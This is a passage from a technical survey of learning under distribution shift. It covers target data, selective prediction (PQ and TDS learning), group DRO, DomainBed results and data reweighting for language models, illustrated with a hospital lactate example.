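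Developers can check whether the choice of criterion matters by training a separate model for each source with enough records, to estimate the best achievable risk on each. If these risks are equal, the worst risk and the worst regret rank all predictors in the same order. If they differ because some outcomes involve more chance, the case for regret is strong, unless there is an absolute limit on error or an opponent. If they differ because of missing measurements, better data may help more than either criterion. Quantiles make sense when there are many domains, the target is drawn at random from the same population, and failure on a few domains is tolerable.

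What the clinic will do without the tool also matters. If it can keep its current practice, the error of that practice is a more useful benchmark than zero or the best predictor in $H$. This benchmark can be hard to beat. Meinshausen and Bühlmann point out that if the current practice is a linear model whose coefficients are a weighted average of the groups' coefficients, any other linear model will do worse on some group.

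## How much target data or a check at deployment adds

Most of the guarantees so far require no data from the target. But a clinic could often supply records for a few patients with known outcomes, a larger batch of records without outcomes, or staff who take over when the tool declines to predict.

### Labelled records in the worst case

If nothing links the target to the sources, a small labelled sample may save almost no source data. Dwork and colleagues give the learner $m$ labelled target records before it decides which of the $k$ sources to sample. Its error at the target must then be within $\varepsilon$ of the error of the worst survivor (a predictor with an error of at most $\beta$ on every source). For some hypothesis classes of VC dimension $d$, the number $n$ of source records must satisfy

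$$\max\Big\{\frac{(\beta-\alpha)^2}{\beta}\,n,\;\;k\,\varepsilon^2 m\Big\}\;\ge\;c\,k\,\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big),$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is the universal predictor's error on the sources. When $m$ is well below $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, the second term is too small, so $n$ has to be about as large as with no target data. Above that scale the learner can ignore the sources, because learning from the target alone takes about that many records.

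The proof again uses one good rule hidden among many, but now the rules are also hard to tell apart on target data. With $\varepsilon$ at one percentage point, the good rule errs on 46% of target patients and every other rule errs on 50%, so one labelled target patient gives at most about 0.005 bits of information about which rule is the good one. With 50 sources and a VC dimension of 100, finding the good rule takes about 94 bits, or roughly 20,000 labelled target patients.

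Information from the target and the sources adds up. With 10,000 labelled target patients, each source still has to supply about half of the bits, so the source requirement falls by about half. With 1,000, it falls by about 5%. The theorem holds only up to constant factors like that half, so it gives only the changeover's order of magnitude. In this example, $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ is about a million.

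The scale drops to $1/\varepsilon$ if every survivor is perfect at the target. In the hard case for this setting, all the rules agree on 92% of target patients, so only the other 8% provide information. About 1,200 labelled patients then contain the 94 bits. A learner without source data can pick any rule that fits all its target records. A rule with an error above $\varepsilon$ fits $m$ records with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, so about 7,200 records are enough for a class of $2^{100}$ rules and a 5% chance of failure.

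These theorems concern the number of source records, and a few target labels can still help once the source data have narrowed the candidates. Suppose 20 survivors remain, one of which makes no errors at the clinic. By the same calculation, 120 labelled patients from the clinic are enough to find a survivor with an error of at most 5% there, even if the worst survivor is wrong about every patient.

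### When a few labels are worth a lot

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, assume a link between one source $P$ and the target $Q$ and ask how much labels from each are worth. The link is a *transfer exponent* $\rho>0$, for which some constant $C$ satisfies

$$\mathcal E_Q(h)^{\rho}\;\le\;C\,\mathcal E_P(h)\qquad\text{for every }h\in H,$$

where $\mathcal E$ is the excess risk over the best predictor in $H$. A small exponent means that a predictor that is nearly optimal at the source is also nearly optimal at the target. With $n_P$ source records and $n_Q$ target records, their method has an excess risk at the target of at most order

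$$\min\Big\{\Big(\frac d{n_P}\Big)^{\frac1{\nu_P\,\rho}},\;\Big(\frac d{n_Q}\Big)^{\frac1{\nu_Q}}\Big\},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The numbers $\nu_P$ and $\nu_Q$ describe the noise in the outcomes and range from 1 (none) to 2 (arbitrary). If $\rho\ge1$ and both outcomes are noisy, no learner can do better in general.

The minimum means that one of the two datasets is enough on its own. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) describes $n_P^{1/\rho}$ as the effective amount of data that the source contributes. For equal noise, a VC dimension of 1 and $C=1$, and ignoring other constants:

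| Transfer exponent | Largest target excess risk if the source's is 1% | Target records that a million source records replace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 3 | 22% | 100 |

A clinic with 200 labelled patients therefore gains almost nothing from their data if the exponent is 1, but if it is 3, those data are more useful than the million source records.

The exponent can be large when the source sees few borderline patients. Suppose the true lactate threshold is 4 at both hospitals, but the source sends most borderline patients elsewhere. The share of its patients with levels between 4 and $4+t$ shrinks like $t^2$ as $t$ gets small, while the target's share shrinks like $t$. A rule whose threshold is too high by $t$ then has an error of order $t^2$ at the source and $t$ at the target, which gives $\rho=2$. A few labelled target patients help because many of them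 are borderline. The exponent from target to source is 1, so a symmetric distance between the hospitals cannot describe how well data transfer in each direction.

The exponent can also be below 1, which Hanneke and Kpotufe call *super-transfer*. If the source specialises in borderline patients and $\rho=1/2$, 1,000 source records are about as useful as a million target records.

Older measures, such as the divergence, can understate how useful source data are. Suppose lactate levels are spread evenly from 0 to 8 at the source and from 0 to 4 at the target, and the true threshold is 2. A rule that flags everyone errs on 25% of source patients and 50% of target patients, so a bound based on the divergence includes a penalty of at least 25 percentage points. But every threshold's target error is at most twice its source error, so the exponent is 1, and a learner can find the threshold almost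 as quickly from source data as from target data.

The learner does not need to know $\rho$:

1. Find the rule with the lowest average loss on the target records.
2. Keep every rule that these records cannot clearly distinguish from it.
3. Among those, return the rule with the lowest average loss on the source records.

With step 2, the learner still does about as well as it would with target data alone, even if the source data are misleading. It would be simpler to train one predictor on each dataset and compare the two on held-out target patients, but that comparison has a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt{n_Q}$, which may be much larger than the source predictor's error.

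The favourable rates are consistent with the worst case of Dwork and colleagues. In their construction, each wrong rule performs exactly as well as the hidden rule on 49 of the 50 sources, so no single source has a finite transfer exponent.

### Target inputs without outcomes

Records from the clinic without outcomes show whether its patients differ from the source patients. But a difference may be harmless, such as a change of units, and the records cannot show which labelling rule applies there.

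A more useful quantity is the share of target patients on whom the rules that fit the source data disagree. Hanneke and Kpotufe use it to decide which labels to buy when source and target labels have different prices. Their procedure spends equal amounts on both and doubles the budget each round. It stops when it has enough target labels to guarantee an excess risk of at most $\varepsilon$, or when the rules that fit the source disagree with the best of them on at most $\varepsilon/4$ of the unlabelled target patients. The total cost is within constant and logarithmic factors of the cost of buying only source labels or only target labels, whichever is cheaper. This result requires the best source predictor to also be optimal at the target, which unlabelled records cannot confirm.

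Unlabelled target records can sometimes replace labelled source records. Ben-David and Urner, whose lower bound was about 800,000 records in the earlier example, also describe settings where a total close to that bound is enough and most of the records can be unlabelled ones from the target. The labelled source sample then only has to be as large as in ordinary learning. Records without outcomes are often much cheaper to collect, so the total is easier to reach, but a small clinic will never have hundreds of thousands of patients.

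A companion paper, *Domain adaptation* (2012), proves that a learner that must choose its predictor from a fixed class can need target data no matter how many source records it has. For example, suppose patients die if their lactate level is below 1 or above 4, and the clinic wants to flag patients above a single threshold. A threshold of 4 misses the patients below 1, and flagging everyone wrongly includes those between 1 and 4. Even if the learner is given the whole labelling rule, it needs inputs from the clinic to determine which mistake is rarer there.

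### Declining individual patients

A tool that may decline to predict can avoid errors on disputed patients without knowing their outcomes. In *PQ learning*, which Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced, the learner has labelled records from $P$ and unlabelled ones from $Q$. It returns a predictor $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs on which to use it. For any $P$ and $Q$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it must achieve

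$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[x\in S\text{ and }h(x)\text{ is wrong}]\;+\;\Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S]\;\le\;\varepsilon .$$

The basic version assumes that one rule from a known class gives every outcome at both hospitals. The second term limits how many *source* patients the tool declines. In general, nothing can limit how many target patients it declines, since all of them may be unlike anyone at the source. But if a group of patients is at most three times as common at the target as at the source, declined patients from that group make up at most $3\varepsilon$ of all target patients.

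Their algorithm, Rejectron, works like this:

1. Fit a rule $h$ to the source records, and begin by accepting every input.
2. Search the class for a rule that agrees with $h$ on the source records but disagrees on as many accepted target records as possible.
3. If it disagrees on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the target records, decline every input on which the two rules differ and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

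In the children's hospital example, if $h$ is the rule $f$, the search finds $g$, and the tool declines the 30% of children on whom $f$ and $g$ disagree. In general, the search cannot stop while $h$ is still wrong about more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the target records, because the true rule fits all the source records and disagrees with $h$ on exactly those target records. Each round removes more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the target records, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds.

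With $n$ records from each hospital, the target error and the share of source patients declined are both of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is the best possible rate in general. When some rule is perfect and the target equals the source, ordinary learning has an error of order $d/n$. For lactate thresholds with 10,000 records from each hospital, their theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the target error is at most 19% and that at most 9% of source patients are declined. With a million records from each, these limits fall to about 2% and 1%.

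The learner needs a batch of target inputs because any fixed filter is easy to exploit. A spammer who finds one image that gets through can send it thousands of times. Rejectron can detect the cluster of copies, but only after the batch has arrived.

Noisy outcomes are a more serious problem for medicine. If the best rule errs on a share $\eta$ of patients at both hospitals, no method can guarantee that errors and declined patients stay below the order of $\sqrt\eta$. Ignoring constants, that is 10% if the best rule errs on 1% of patients and 35% if it errs on 12%.

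### Accepting or rejecting the whole target

A coarser check either approves the tool for the clinic or refuses. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define such a learner, known as a TDS learner, by two conditions, each of which must hold with high probability:

- If it accepts, its predictor has a target error of at most $\varepsilon$.
- If the target's inputs have the same distribution as the source's, it accepts.

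The basic algorithm compares *moments*, the averages of products of up to $j$ measurements, because testing whether the two distributions are equal can take a number of patients exponential in the number of measurements $p$. If any moments differ too much, the algorithm rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree $j$ to the source outcomes and predicts from its sign. The squared difference between two such polynomials is also a polynomial, so when enough moments match, it has nearly the same average at both hospitals. If the true rule always lies between two polynomials that almost coincide at the source, the fitted polynomial's accuracy carries over to the target. For 100 measurements and products of up to four of them, the algorithm has to compare about 4.6 million moments.

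The running time depends on the rules and on the source's inputs, whose distribution is assumed to have a known form:

| Rules | Source inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| A cut-off on a weighted sum of measurements, no noise | Gaussian | $p^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$ |
| The same, with noise | Gaussian, or independent fair coin tosses | $p^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Decision trees of size $s$, with noise | Independent fair coin tosses | $p^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon))}$ |
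| Any convex region | Gaussian | At least $2^{\Omega(p)}$ |

Ordinary learning of convex regions to a fixed accuracy takes only about $2^{\sqrt p}$ steps, up to constants and logarithms in the exponent, so certifying a predictor for a new hospital can be much harder than learning it.

With noise, the guarantee weakens to an error of at most a constant times $\lambda$, plus $\varepsilon$, where the joint error $\lambda$ is the smallest combined source and target error that any single rule achieves. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on $\lambda$ is unavoidable. If the clinic's patients have the same measurements as the source's but opposite outcomes, the second condition requires the learner to accept, and its predictor may be wrong about every one of them.

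The first algorithms could also reject because of a tiny shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) adds the requirement that the learner accept small shifts, and shows that any PQ learner can be made tolerant.

### Computing costs

Rejectron needs a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any labelled dataset, which is NP-hard even for some very simple classes. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that approving or refusing a whole hospital is no easier than deciding patient by patient if the source distribution can be arbitrary. Researchers had hoped it might be easier. The proof converts any efficient TDS learner, which accepts or rejects a whole hospital, into an efficient PQ learner, which decides for each patient. If the TDS learner accepts,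 its predictor can be used for every patient. If it rejects, it has distinguished a sample of target patients from a sample of source patients, which yields a weak test of which hospital a single patient came from. The conversion uses such tests to split the inputs into regions where either the TDS learner accepts or nearly all the patients come from one hospital. The PQ learner declines to predict only in regions that consist almost entirely of target patients.

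An efficient TDS learner for cut-offs on weighted sums, with an arbitrary source, would also learn *DNF formulas* (such as "high lactate and low blood pressure, or fever and confusion") efficiently, a problem that has been open for decades. This is the first evidence that TDS learning is hard in this setting. One way around the difficulty is to let the learner query the outcomes of source inputs it chooses before it sees the target. The same paper gives an efficient PQ learner for these cut-off rules using such queries, but a hospital cannot look up the outcome of a patient it never treated.

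Assuming a known source distribution can also make PQ learning faster. For DNF formulas of size $s$ and a source distribution in which the yes-or-no measurements are independent fair coin tosses, *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) reduces the time from $p^{\tilde O(\sqrt s)}$ to $p^{O(\log^2 s)}$, at a fixed accuracy. Among patients to whom the predictor gives the same label, the filter repeatedly looks for a polynomial that is much larger on the target patients than on the source patients, and declines the target patients for whom the polynomial's value is extreme.

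They also improve the guarantee for noisy outcomes. If the tool may decline a share $r$ of source patients, its target error is at most

$$e_Q+\frac{e_P+e^*}{r}+\varepsilon,$$

where $e_P$ and $e_Q$ are the errors of the best joint rule at the two hospitals and $e^*$ is the lowest source error in the class. If all three are 1% and $r$ is 20%, the bound is 11% plus $\varepsilon$. If all three are 12%, it is above 100%.

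*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends selective prediction to imitation learning. The system learns to copy an expert's actions and may stop when the environment behaves differently from the training environment.

### Who gets declined

The patients a tool declines may all belong to one group, such as the children in an adult-trained system. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against PQ learning in such cases. For example, if software that infers gender from photographs fails mainly on people with dark skin, they prefer collecting more diverse training data or not using machine learning at all. Declined patients are also good candidates to label first. At the children's hospital, the outcome of a single child on whom $f$ and $g$ disagree is enough to decide between them, while the outcomes of the other 70% of patients don't help.

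## Whether robust training beats pooled training in practice

If the target can be any mixture of the sources, the predictor that minimises the highest risk across sources also minimises the worst-case target risk. But training may not find this predictor, because large neural networks can fit their training records perfectly and still fail on new cases from the same source. The result also doesn't cover the many real targets that aren't mixtures of the sources.

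### Group DRO and memorised examples

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested group DRO, which has the same objective as agnostic federated learning. They chose three tasks in which an irrelevant attribute usually predicts the label, and treated each combination of attribute and label as a group.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
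|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds | Water or land in the background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Tell blond hair from dark hair | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Words such as "never" | 206,175 | 1,521 sentences that follow and contain such a word |

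Their algorithm adapts the game with changing weights to large networks. In each round, it draws one training example from a random group, raises that group's weight according to the loss on the example, and updates the network with a step proportional to the weight. This takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. An earlier algorithm for language models, by Oren and colleagues, chose the group with the highest average loss in each round, which sometimes made training unstable.

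The first results were disappointing. The table gives accuracy on new examples from each model's worst group.

| Worst-group accuracy | Pooled, full training | Group DRO, full training | Pooled, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With full training, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but made almost no difference on the other two datasets. The networks classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group correctly, whichever objective they were trained with. When the loss is close to zero in every group, neither the average loss nor the worst group's loss can fall much further, so reweighting the groups has little effect. A network can reach this point by memorising the 1,387 blond men in CelebA, which doesn't help it classify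 blond men it has never seen.

With *regularisation*, meaning any technique that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, the choice of objective affects the result again. One form is to stop training early, before the network can fit every group, so it has to be less accurate on some of them. On Waterbirds, pooled training was less accurate on the smallest group. It classified only 7.1% of its worst group's training examples correctly, compared with 74.2% for group DRO. Because the network had memorised less, its accuracy on the training examples carried over better to new ones. A strong penalty on large network weights had a similar effect on the two image datasets but didn't help on MultiNLI.

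The rise from 6.7% to 86.0% exaggerates the benefit of group DRO, because early stopping hurts pooled training. Sagawa and colleagues also tuned each method separately, and included a simpler method that samples equally from every group:

| Worst-group accuracy | Pooled | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

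Group DRO beats pooled training by 28, 41 and 11 points in worst-group accuracy, while its average accuracy is 1.4 to 3.5 points lower. On the two image datasets, equal sampling gets almost 90% of this gain. On MultiNLI, equal sampling does worse than pooled training, apparently because it gives the rare group too much weight.

If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, training with some fixed set of group weights gives the same solution as group DRO, although finding those weights is as hard as solving the group DRO problem. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two examples in which the lowest achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but every fixed weighting leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.

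Networks also overfit small groups more than large ones. In the Waterbirds model with a strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test examples than on training examples in the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower in the largest. Adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples counters this by making the learner fit small groups more closely. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

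Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson showed in 2022 that an even simpler remedy can be enough. They retrained only the last layer of a pooled network, on a small dataset with equal numbers from each group, and matched or beat more complicated methods on standard tests of this kind. This suggests that the pooled network had already learned to recognise the bird but gave the background too much weight. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) points out that such methods usually require someone to know the misleading attribute in advance.

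### DomainBed

In those experiments, every test group also appears in the training data. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods on domains that were absent from training. Their software, DomainBed, included seven image datasets and nine methods. It trains on all domains but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for every domain. They gave each method 20 random choices of settings such as the learning rate and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

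They argue that a method is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings, since the learner has no target data on which to try them out. They compared three rules:

- Choose the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out records from the sources. This assumes that the target resembles the sources.
- Leave out one source at a time, train on the rest and test on the one left out. This assumes that the domains are random draws from one population.
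- Choose the settings with the highest accuracy on target records. No real learner could do this, but it shows how much the choice of settings matters.

| Average accuracy on hidden domains | Pooled | Group DRO | Invariant risk minimisation | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out source records | 67.0% | 65.5% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| Leaving out one source | 63.8% | 61.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
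| Target records | 68.9% | 68.4% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

No method beat pooled training by more than one point on average under any of the rules. Group DRO did worse than pooled training under all three. Under the first rule, three quarters of its shortfall came from DomainNet, where it scored 33.7% and pooled training scored 41.2%. On the other six datasets it trailed by an average of 0.4 points. DomainNet's sources range from photographs to doodles and cluttered infographics, so one very hard source may have dominated training, as noisy hospitals do in the theory.

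Pooled training also beat the best published results on four datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and they concede that some of the other methods might improve just as much with the same changes. Results for pooled training can vary a lot between studies. On PACS, it scored 79.9% in the comparison by Dai and colleagues and 85.7% in DomainBed.

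These averages don't measure worst-case performance, which group DRO is designed to improve. A method that raised accuracy on the hardest hidden domain but lowered it on the others could succeed by the worst-case standard and still rank below pooled training on average.

How settings are chosen can matter more than which method is used. On the coloured digits, invariant risk minimisation averaged 51.8% with settings chosen on source records and 70.2% with settings chosen on target records, while pooled training rose only from 52.0% to 58.5%. Choosing on source records favours settings that let the network use colour, because colour predicts the label well there. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that information about the target can leak in even under DomainBed's first two rules, because researchers may have used target results to decide which range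 of settings to search.

Researchers also disagree about which realistic rule for choosing settings is better. In DomainBed, testing on held-out records from the sources worked better than leaving out whole sources. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, found the reverse with linear models, whose regularisation they could tune more precisely. Their models also needed stronger regularisation for new domains than for the sources, so settings chosen on the sources' own held-out records will regularise too weakly for the target.

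### Theoretical arguments for pooled training

Some theorems also explain why pooled training is hard to beat. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, study a repeated game. In each round, the learner chooses a predictor, an adversary then chooses a mixture of the sources, and the learner incurs its predictor's loss on that mixture. After $T$ rounds, the learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single predictor for the same sequence of mixtures.

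Pooled training on all the earlier rounds is an optimal strategy. Suppose the prediction is a single number, the loss is squared error, and the adversary can make the outcome 0 or 1. Pooled training then predicts the average outcome so far. A new outcome moves this average by at most $1/t$ in round $t$, so the adversary gains less and less from an unexpected outcome. Total regret over $T$ rounds grows like $\log T$. After 1,000 rounds that is about 7, ignoring constants, or 0.007 per round. If the adversary may also use mixtures with negative weights, a version of pooled training with added noise is optimal, but finding good predictors becomes computationally hard.

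This result doesn't mean that pooled training is best for a single clinic. The learner in the game gets feedback on each target before facing the next, and its benchmark is the best predictor over all rounds together. A clinic that installs a tool once plays only one round, and minimising the largest source risk is still the right objective there when the target is a mixture of the sources.

Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, assume instead that the domains are random draws from one population and share a labelling rule. With $m$ records from each of $n$ domains, they prove that the average error of pooled training on new domains exceeds the lowest possible in the hypothesis class by at most the order of

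$$\frac1{\sqrt{mn}}+\frac1{\sqrt n},$$

and that no learner can guarantee a faster rate. With four sources and 10,000 records from each, the first term is 0.005 and the second is 0.5, ignoring constants. More records from the same four sources would therefore barely help. The rate is no better if all the domains lie within a fixed distance of one another, or if they all contain the same kinds of input. Wang, Wu and Zhang also blame the weak benchmark results on too few training domains, and prove a lower bound on how many any learner needs.

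These theorems still leave room to improve on pooled training. When the complexity of the class shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, Gouk and colleagues' lower bound is only about a tenth of their upper bound for pooled training, so another method could be much better and still have the same rate. The lower bound also comes from the hardest problems that fit the assumptions. A learner that knows a symmetry or a causal graph faces a smaller set of problems, which may exclude the hardest ones. The theorem is about average error over domains, so it doesn't apply to error on the worst domain.

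### What pretraining has already covered

DomainBed's networks were trained to classify photographs before they were trained on the source data. Newer methods start from CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of images with captions, and score much higher. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, ask how much of this improvement comes from the methods.

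CLIP turns images and captions into lists of numbers that it can compare. Before any training on the sources, each test image was scored by how closely CLIP matched it to a caption with the correct label, such as "a photo of a dog". This score strongly predicted whether the finished model would classify the image correctly. Accuracy was close to zero for images with low scores and nearly perfect for images with high ones. A test image's similarity to the nearest image in the pretraining data was a much weaker predictor.

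They then split five of the DomainBed datasets into images that CLIP had already matched well and images that it had not. On the well-matched images, some methods beat a model trained on the target domain. On the others, all methods did poorly, and the recent CLIPood scored slightly lower than a combination of two older methods. Much of the progress on these benchmarks may therefore come from better pretraining.

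Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that pretraining data may already include the test domains, because web-scale datasets contain sketches, cartoons and paintings as well as photographs. If so, a good score on sketches is still useful to know, but it doesn't show that the model can generalise to a style it has never seen.

Pretraining has not stopped models from relying on misleading correlations either. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* collected questions about images that can lead models to rely on such correlations. The best vision-language model in its mid-2025 tests answered 37.9% correctly.

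### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shifts

Robust and invariant methods should help most when a shortcut that works at the sources fails at the target. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks contain no such shortcut. On these benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the sources are usually more accurate on the target too, and pooled training is often the most accurate. If there were such a shortcut, the models that relied on it most would do well at the sources and badly at the target.

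*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds harmful shifts within the target data of several widely used benchmarks. It uses an algorithm to search that data for groups of similar examples on which the usual relation between source and target accuracy does not hold. Suppose a shortcut works for 80% of the target's images. A model that uses it gets 90% of those right and 45% of the rest, for an average of 81%. A model that ignores it gets 80% right everywhere. The first model has the higher average, even though it fails on more than half of the images where the shortcut is wrong.

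Robust training can still beat pooled training by a wide margin when the shift is harmful. The method in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) beat pooled training on the target by 38.9 points on Waterbirds, 49.5 on CelebA and 6.6 on coloured digits. However, it used a few unlabelled target images, so these results show what robust training can do with some information about the target, which domain generalisation methods don't have.

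The largest recent comparison covers data that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on six datasets, and chose all settings on source records. They conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal improvements over pooled training. Their numbers are somewhat more favourable than that:

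| Average accuracy on unseen domains | Pooled | MOOSA | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens (video, sound and motion) | 63.0% | 67.5% | 74.5% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons (same inputs) | 67.9% | 70.2% | 91.7% |
| Faults in motors (vibration and sound) | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment (video, sound and text) | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

MOOSA gives the network extra tasks during training, such as reconstructing one kind of input from another. Its average accuracy was 1 to 8 points higher than that of pooled training in all ten comparisons with several source domains. But it was not always the best method, and rankings changed from task to task. MBCD, which did best on kitchen videos without sound, came last on motor faults. None of these methods trains for the worst mixture, so the results are evidence about specialised methods in general, not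 group DRO. Most of the gains are also much smaller than the gap to a model trained on the target, especially for motors.

### Reweighting the data for language models

One problem with group DRO is that a network can memorise the correct label for every training image, which brings the training loss close to zero in every group. This problem does not arise with language models, because text is partly unpredictable and large models are usually trained on each text only once. Their loss therefore stays well above zero, and lowering it on one kind of text can raise it on another even without extra regularisation.

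Another problem is that the source with the highest loss may simply be the noisiest. DoReMi (Xie and colleagues, 2023) therefore reweights sources by *excess loss*, the amount by which a model's loss exceeds that of a reference model. It runs group DRO on a small model, then uses the average weights as the proportions of each source in a large model's training data. In the main test, the small model had 280 million parameters and the large one had 8 billion. The large model's average accuracy on a set of tasks was 6.5 points higher than with the dataset's default proportions, and it reached the default model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps.

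The default proportions are not necessarily a strong baseline, though. In 2024, Chen, Hu and colleagues compared equal sampling from every source with DoReMi and several other existing methods for choosing proportions. None of these methods consistently had a lower average perplexity than equal sampling. This doesn't settle whether worst-case weights help the worst source, since the comparison used the average.

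Reweighting has also had little success when developers turn a finished language model into a classifier. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests malicious-prompt classifiers on datasets absent from their training. A classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B performed 8.4 points worse on these datasets than ordinary tests suggested. The researchers tried seven standard remedies, including three kinds of reweighting, on this model or a larger Gemma model. The changes ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7.

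The remedy that hurt performance most removed the parts of the model's internal representation that identify a prompt's dataset. Those parts also carried information about whether the prompt was malicious, so the classifier got worse. Reweighting doesn't remove this overlap, because it only changes how much each prompt counts. The researchers did not try every setting, so better tuning might still help.

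### Telling the explanations apart

Robust training may gain little over pooled training in a given experiment for at least four reasons, which call for different remedies: it may prepare the model for the wrong targets, it may overfit, the benchmark may contain no harmful shift, or pretraining may have already covered the target.

Adversarial training can lower accuracy on new domains when the target family leaves out the ways those domains differ. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained networks to withstand tiny changes to the pixels. The protection carried over to unseen PACS domains, where accuracy under attack rose from 0.3% to 56.7%. But accuracy on unaltered images fell from 80.2% to 75.3% on PACS, and from 44.1% to 27.5% on photographs from wildlife cameras. The training achieved its objective, but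 the differences between cartoons and photographs are not small pixel changes.

Changing the sources can show whether the target family is the problem. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tests existing methods on coloured digits, where colour predicts the label in one direction at two sources and in the opposite direction at the target. The methods failed at the target, even after a third source with the usual direction was added. When the third source had the reversed direction instead, accuracy at the worst domain came much closer to accuracy at the others, which shows that the methods could ignore colour but needed data in which it was misleading.

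For a new task, a researcher could run the tests in this order:

1. Compare group DRO with pooled training on new records from each source. If group DRO has a lower worst loss on the training records but not on the new ones, it is overfitting. If both losses are close to zero in training, the objective has no effect, and the next step is to regularise more strongly.
2. If group DRO wins on the sources but not on the target, add a source that differs from the others in the same way as the target does. If group DRO now wins on the target too, the original target family was too narrow.
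3. If pooled training wins on the target, build a second target in which a known shortcut points the wrong way. If the ranking reverses there, the first target had no harmful shift.
4. Repeat the comparison from a network whose pretraining data contain nothing like the target. If pooled training loses much more accuracy than group DRO does, pretraining was hiding the difference between them.

If both methods still fail, the researcher can retrain the last layer on labelled target records. High accuracy would mean that the network has useful features but combines them badly. If accuracy stays low, the features don't separate the classes at the target, and no reweighting of the last layer can fix that. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) lists this as a separate kind of failure.
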